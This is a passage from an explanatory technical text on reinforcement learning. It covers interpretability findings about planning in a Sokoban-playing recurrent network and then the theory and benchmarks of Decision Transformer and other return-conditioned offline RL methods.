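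The network failed on boards much larger than those in training because activity faded before the two ends of a path could meet. The researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to address this by multiplying the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2, which let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. A factor of 1.4 could leave it stuck in a loop.

### Is there a model, an evaluation and a search?

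Taufeeque and colleagues describe the extension kernels as part of a transition model. The kernels encode where a box ends up after each kind of push, and negative activity at walls excludes impossible moves. This goes beyond the theorem that a sufficiently general agent's choices reveal its environment's transition probabilities, because the researchers found some of that knowledge in particular weights. But the network has no function that takes a board and a push and returns the next board. The kernels also favor straight paths over turns, which is a search preference rather than a fact about Sokoban, so the weights that encode what a push does also help decide which pushes the network considers.

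The network has an explicit value estimate, which a probe can recover almost perfectly from the memory as a whole. The estimate probably reflects how many squares the planned path covers, since the number of remaining steps largely determines the return. A planner, however, needs to compare the values of different plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate value for each plan and found none.

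Their 2025 paper gives a different answer. It compares the path channels themselves to a function that values each action, because they carry favorable signals from targets and unfavorable ones from obstacles, and the strongest signal wins. But the paper notes that an ordinary value function would give a longer path a lower value, since each step reduces the total reward, whereas the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length.

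The researchers showed this by placing two unfinished routes in the memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left the long route three squares short and the short route two, it chose the short one. Normally both routes start from nothing, so the shorter one tends to connect first and be chosen. Breadth-first search similarly finds shortest routes by stopping at the first one to reach the target, without comparing lengths.

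The two papers also differ on whether the network searches. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It concludes, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. The 2025 paper shows that the network keeps rival routes active at the same time, and can abandon bad ones and settle on one. This is search by most ordinary standards, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence from the look-ahead experiments on Leela. It still does not meet the 2024 definition if the evaluation has to reflect the return.

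The parts are therefore much less separate than MuZero's. A single number in a "box right" channel represents both where a box will go and the agent's intention to push it there, and it also determines whether the agent chooses that route over the alternatives. Changing that number changes all three. The clearest division is between the channels that hold paths and the eight that convert them into the next move. Editing those eight changed the agent's action about 99% of the time.

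### Has anyone found the goal?

Bush and colleagues infer a goal from what the network's plans have in common. They tested the network on levels with boxes and targets but no agent. It could not affect these levels, yet it still formed routes from boxes to targets, as if connecting them were the aim of the search. In some cases it later lost the plan, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the DRC a mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They cite its planning process and the value-like signals in its path channels, which, unlike the training reward, ignore path length.

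This shows that the network has a process that reliably leads toward targets, but not that it represents its goal separately. The obvious place to look for such a representation is the input-layer weights that start paths next to targets. Someone could try to change those weights so that paths start next to another feature, such as a particular kind of wall, and see whether the rest of the network then brings boxes there. The interventions described above changed moves and routes, but not the aim of bringing boxes to targets. Moving a target on the board would also redirect the agent, but it would change the agent's situation rather than its goal.

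Even a successful edit might not transfer the whole goal. The signals that stop a path at a target, the rules of thumb for avoiding ruined levels and the preference for finishing quickly all developed under the old reward and are spread over many weights. Taufeeque and colleagues hope their work will encourage research on identifying a network's goal. They also list behavior they can't yet explain, including how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, and why moving an obstacle or the agent slightly can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

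### How much does the grid help?

The DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban. Its memory has a position for every square, and its kernels reach one square, the distance a push moves a box. A push to the right has the same effect everywhere on the board, so the network has to learn it only once. A plan made of arrows on squares is therefore close to the easiest kind for the network to form.

The comparison with flat LSTMs supports this objection. Without a grid-shaped memory, the agent solved 74% of levels instead of 99%, and extra thinking time didn't help the one flat LSTM tested with it. Guez and colleagues conclude that memory with a spatial layout contributed significantly to their results in grid puzzles.

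A grid structure is not enough by itself. VIN has one, along with a built-in planning procedure, and solved only 56% of levels. Recurrence doesn't seem to be essential for forming a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, which has no memory and must recompute its plan at every move. A probe on all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the DRC's 86.4%. The ResNet was worse at finding correct plans, and it also processes the board as a grid, so this result doesn't answer the objection.

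The grid also made the plan easier to find. Bush and colleagues probed individual squares because both the game and the network are organized as grids. If a flat network stored the same plan spread across its whole memory, their simplest probe would have missed it. The flat LSTM did not benefit from thinking time, which suggests it had no such plan, but nobody has examined a flat LSTM as closely as the DRC.

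The objection limits how far the result generalizes, but reward alone still produced a planning process in this network, with no search to imitate. How often that happens elsewhere is unknown. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of it in Mini PacMan, another grid-based game, and leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment whose structure doesn't match its own. One test would be to train a DRC on Sokoban boards whose squares are all shuffled in the same way, so that neighboring squares in the game are no longer neighbors in the network's memory.

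## Decision Transformer: asking for a return

The user gives Decision Transformer its goal as an input, a number that specifies how much reward to obtain. There is therefore less need to search its network for a goal than with the Sokoban agent, where nobody has yet found the part that holds it. One network reads the recent history and the requested return and outputs an action, with no separate world model, value function or planner.

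Using reward as an input is an idea older than Decision Transformer. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving an agent commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The agent's network takes a desired reward and outputs an action, the reverse of a value function, which predicts reward from an action. Any stretch of recorded experience is a correct example of some command. If an agent earned 3 points in ten steps, its first action in that stretch is an example of how to do so. A recording of 1,000 steps contains about half a million stretches of different lengths, and a network can learn from them by supervised learning.

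Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working algorithm. They trained an agent on its best episodes so far, asked it for returns at or somewhat above the average of the best ones, and added the new episodes to its data. The agent matched or beat standard methods on some tasks. Because it trained on poor episodes only early on, it may not reliably produce low returns when asked for them.

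### One network and one loss

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the same idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't collect more. They used the architecture of GPT language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, and wrote each episode as

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

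Here s is a state, a is an action, and R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the undiscounted sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. The network sees the last K steps (30 or 50 in the Atari games) and learns to predict each action from the items before it. For continuous actions, the loss is the average of

(aₜ − âₜ)²

where âₜ is the predicted action. For discrete actions, it is cross-entropy. The loss has no term for the next state or the reward. Chen and colleagues tried adding predictions of states and returns, but these didn't improve performance.

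To run the agent, the user picks a return to request, R̂₁, such as 100. If the first action earns 10, the program lowers the request to 90 for the next step, and it keeps subtracting each reward until the episode ends. A penalty raises the request. Srivastava and colleagues found that in LunarLander, penalties could push the request above any return the agent could still achieve, so they capped it.

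### Scores against value-based methods

Chen and colleagues mainly compared Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based method for recorded data that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. They also trained the same network to imitate the recorded actions without giving it any returns, using either all the data or only the 10% from the highest-scoring episodes. The Atari data consisted of 500,000 steps from another agent's training. In the table, random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100.

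| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitation, all data | Imitation, best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Decision Transformer scored far below CQL in Qbert and close to or above it in the other games. Its Breakout scores varied so much between the three training runs (a standard deviation of 97.5) that its lead there is uncertain. On nine data sets from simulated walking and running robots, it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score.

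Requesting a high return might only make the network copy the best episodes. On eight larger control data sets of mediocre or mixed quality, imitating the best 10% did just as well as Decision Transformer, averaging 56.7 to its 56.1. Imitation did much worse in Atari, where data were scarce, so Decision Transformer must have learned something useful from the weaker episodes too.

Decision Transformer has a clear advantage over CQL when rewards arrive late. In one test, an agent passed through three rooms and earned a reward at a door in the last one, but only if it had picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. CQL has to carry the value of the door back to the key through many Bellman updates, while Decision Transformer's return-to-go already includes the final reward at the first action.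 Imitating only the successful episodes worked about as well (95.1%).

In the same environment, Chen and colleagues trained a version that also predicted returns. Its estimated chance of success changed with events such as picking up the key. The same transformer can therefore also act as a value function when its loss includes return prediction.

### What a request selects

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote down what such a network learns if it has unlimited data and fits them perfectly. The probability of action a in state s, given a requested return R, is

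P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The first factor is how often the recorded agents took the action in that state. The second is how often they ended up with exactly R after taking it. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In the column of three squares, suppose the recorded agents tossed a coin at every step and only the bottom exit pays 1. From the middle square, an agent that goes down first later leaves by the bottom exit with probability 0.75, and one that goes up first does so with probability 0.25. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore goes down with probability

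0.5 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.75

and up otherwise. At the top square it always turns back, because no recorded agent that left there earned anything. It always obtains its return of 1, but it takes four steps on average instead of two. The return-to-go has no discount, so slow successes count as much as fast ones. Schmidhuber's commands avoid this by including a time limit. In an example of Chen and colleagues', where an agent has to find the shortest path through a graph, each step costs 1 point.

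The second factor in the formula, P(R | s, a), depends on both the environment and what the recorded agents did after the action. Like a value function, it therefore mixes the transitions with an old policy, but it gives the probability of one particular return instead of averaging over the possible returns.

### A bet that pays one time in ten

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a bet. The safe action always gives a reward of 5. The bet gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 1. The data contain 100 episodes of each, with 10 winning bets.

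| Requested return | Matching episodes | What the agent does | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 winning bets | Always bets | 1 |
| 5 | 100 safe choices | Always plays safe | 5 |
| 0 | 90 losing bets | Always bets | 1 |

An agent asked for a return of 10 always bets, because every episode that returned 10 contained a bet. It earns 1 on average, the same as an agent asked for 0. More data wouldn't help, because winning bets would still be the only episodes that returned 10. A value-based agent would compare the average returns, 5 for playing safe and 1 for betting, and play safe.

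Here the user could fix the problem by asking for 5, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where no request works. In a numerical version of their example, a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1, and the recorded agents took the good action 10% of the time and the bad one 90% of the time. Episodes with a return of 1 are then split evenly between the two actions, each making up 9% of all episodes. An agent asked for 1 therefore chooses between the actions with equal probability and averages 0.5, when it could average 0.9 by always taking the good one. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, gives a lower average.

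### Taking luck out of the label

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that an agent trained this way can reliably achieve a requested result only if knowing that an episode had that result doesn't change the predictions of how the environment responded. In the gamble, knowing that an episode returned 10 raises the probability that the bet won from 0.1 to 1, so the condition fails. A return of 5 meets the condition, because knowing it doesn't change the predicted outcome of the safe action.

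They point out that this problem did not show up on the usual benchmarks because those benchmarks are nearly deterministic, so an action sequence that worked once will work again.

The proposed repair, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into groups. A second network uses an episode's group to help predict its actions, and a third uses it to help predict the next state. Training favors groups that help predict actions and penalizes groups that help predict next states. Groups that separated winning bets from losing ones would be penalized, because an episode's group would reveal whether its bet was going to win, so winning and losing bets end up together.

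ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains a Decision Transformer on the new labels. In the gamble, all the bets would get a label of 1 and the safe choices a label of 5. A request for 5 selects the safe action, and no episode is labeled 10 any more.

Paster and colleagues tested this on three tasks involving chance. In a gamble with three actions, where the best possible average was 1, Decision Transformer's best result was −0.02 and ESPER's was 1. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, ESPER succeeded in 81% of games, CQL in 70% and Decision Transformer in 57%. Training Decision Transformer on all 5 million frames of the 2048 recordings, rather than 5% of them, did not improve its performance. In Connect Four, against an opponent with a random weakness, ESPER won nearly every game. The paper reports conflicting average returns for Decision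 Transformer in this game, 0.8 in its table and at most 0.2 in its text.

The repair brings back two of the parts that Decision Transformer had dropped, a model of the environment (the network that predicts next states) and a value estimate (a group's average return). It uses both before the policy trains. Paster and colleagues warn that the method may fail where no network can learn a decent model, and that its two-sided training is sensitive to its settings. Schmidhuber had suggested a similar remedy in 2019, commanding an expected reward instead of an actual one. When chance affects the next state as well as the reward, his version estimates that expectation by dynamic programming, the family of methods based on Bellman updates.

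### When the best policy is within reach

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a guarantee for environments with little randomness. Suppose that each action leads to its usual reward and next state except with probability ε, that at least a fraction α of recorded episodes from each starting state achieved the requested return, and that the request falls by each reward received. With H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's average return then falls short of the request by at most

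ε (1/α + 2) H²

With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the episodes achieved the requested return, the bound rises to 10.2 and guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero, and the agent is optimal if the user asks for the best possible return and the data contain it. The user has to know that return, whereas a value-based agent would estimate it.

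The requirement that the data contain the best return is demanding, because the data can include every step needed to earn that return from a state without including an episode that does so. Suppose some recorded agents walked from A to B and then into a dead end, while others started at C and walked through B to a goal worth 1. No episode that started at A earned anything, so the returns don't show any benefit in going from A to B. A Bellman update would give B a value of 1 from the second group of episodes and pass it back to A. Combining parts of different episodes in this way is called stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned training can't do it in general, even with unlimited data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the method's central limitation.

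Even when the best return occurs in the data, it can be extremely rare. In another of their examples, one first action lets the agent earn up to 1 per step and the other up to 0.5 per step, but the recorded agents seldom took advantage of the better action for long. Most episodes with a moderate return therefore began with the worse action. A request leads to the better action only if it asks for more than the worse one can earn, and the number of episodes needed to learn the right response to such a request grows as 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes. Dynamic programming needs only enough examples of each transition.

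Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In one, the data came from a point that drifted at random around a plane. The reward was 1 in a central goal region and −1 in a ring around it, so almost no recorded episode had a positive return. The return-conditioned agents never learned to earn a positive return, but they did well when the reward rose gradually toward the goal. Value-based methods also outperformed them on most of the standard data sets, especially on mazes that required stitching.

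The main exception was a data set of 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen, on which Decision Transformer did best. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, the value-based methods caught up. Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge that value-based methods are often unstable in practice and hard to debug, and recommend return conditioning when its conditions hold.

### Asking for more than the data contain

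A user with mediocre data will want to request a higher return than any recorded episode achieved. Chen and colleagues found that this sometimes works. In Seaquest, requesting a high enough return produced higher returns than the best recorded episode.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that asking for a return above the best in the data often hurts performance. They tested Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler return-conditioned agent without a transformer, on a simulated walker. The return RvS achieved rose with the requested return up to about the best in the data. With low-quality data, RvS's performance then dropped sharply as the requested return rose further, while Decision Transformer's did not.

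Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Decision Transformer is reliable because it can ignore the requested return. The return is a separate item in its sequence, and its attention layers can give that item little weight. When they merged the return with the state into a single item, so that the network couldn't ignore it, performance fell under high requests, as it had with RvS. Stable scores therefore don't prove that the agent is following the request. An agent that acts as if the user had asked for 100 when they asked for 200 may be safer, but the user has less control over it.

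Their remedy gives more weight to high-return episodes in training. For RvS, it also adds a loss that trains the agent to respond to impossibly high requests with the actions from its best episodes. The remedy improved RvS by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8% on simulated locomotion, without anyone tuning the request by hand.

### Learning what to request

Two studies from 2025 prove new guarantees by changing how the system chooses its request.

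Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address stitching in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* At every step, their method, R²CSL, requests the highest return that any recorded episode achieved from the current state, instead of lowering one initial request as rewards arrive. A second network learns to predict this highest return. In the example with A, B and C, an agent that reaches B would request 1 and head for the goal, whatever it had requested at A. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as any policy with a conventional request. They also prove that an extended version, which looks further ahead when choosing the request, can find the best policy that the data support. Earlier proofs of this kind had needed dynamic programming.

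They compared the methods by their total scores on nine locomotion data sets. With three fixed ways of setting the request, RvS totaled between 491 and 524, and the best setting varied by data set. Raising the request cut the score from 43 to 25 on mediocre cheetah data but raised it from 65 to 106 on mixed mediocre and expert walker data. Learned requests raised the RvS total to 602. Decision Transformer improved less, from 673 to 688. QT, a transformer that also uses learned action values, reached 808. On medium-sized mazes, RvS scored below 1 out of 100 with or without learned requests, so the guarantee has not yet produced much stitching where it is needed most.

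Learned requests also don't solve the problem of luck. In the gamble, the highest recorded return is 10, so R²CSL's definition leads the agent to bet. In practice, the second network predicts a high percentile of the returns instead of the maximum. The 99th percentile in the gamble is still 10. The 90th is 5, which would happen to be right, but if the bet won 30% of the time, the 90th percentile would also be 10, even though the bet would return only 3 on average.

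Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that take two requests, one for reward and one for a safety cost such as the number of collisions. Some agents exceeded the requested cost, and others were needlessly cautious.

Wachi and colleagues proved that if the environment is nearly deterministic and the data cover the request, the gap between requested and achieved returns consists mostly of a small bias and a random part proportional to H²/√n, where n is the number of recorded episodes. A hundred times as many episodes would cut the random part to a tenth. The gap also changes smoothly with the request, so testing one request helps predict the results of similar ones. They use this to calibrate the agent after training, starting with cautious requests, measuring the results, and moving only to requests that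 are very likely to be safe. They also proved that, with high probability, the agent stays within the safety limit throughout and the method ends up with nearly the best requests. The user therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent to deliver exactly what was requested.

### How much, but not what

A user can request a different return from a trained Decision Transformer in every episode without changing any weights. Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tried, and almost equal in Pong and on two of the robots. They compare the requested return to a prompt for a language model. They also note that most earlier work on controlling generated text used a fixed category, whereas the requested return changes as the agent receives rewards.

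How a Decision Transformer responds to a requested return depends on its training data. Suppose the designers of the column of squares move the reward from the bottom exit to the top one. A Decision Transformer asked for a return of 1 still leaves by the bottom exit, because that is how agents earned 1 in its data. To correct this, the designers would have to recompute the return of every recorded episode under the new reward and retrain the whole network, whereas Plan2Explore could keep its world model. If the recorded agents had always walked down, the new returns would all be 0, and retraining would not teach the network to leave by the top exit.

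A requested return also doesn't distinguish between two ways of earning the same amount. If both exits gave a reward of 1, an agent asked for a return of 1 would choose each exit with a probability proportional to how often the recorded agents had taken it. In this respect, a requested return contains less information than a planning agent's reward function, which assigns a reward to each outcome.

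Schmidhuber anticipated this too and proposed adding other commands, such as a particular state in which the agent should finish. Wachi and colleagues' safety cost is another such input. These inputs give the user more control over the agent's behavior, but only over features that the designers can identify in the recorded episodes. To make the agent use the top exit, someone has to label each episode with the exit it reached, and the data must include episodes that ended at the top.
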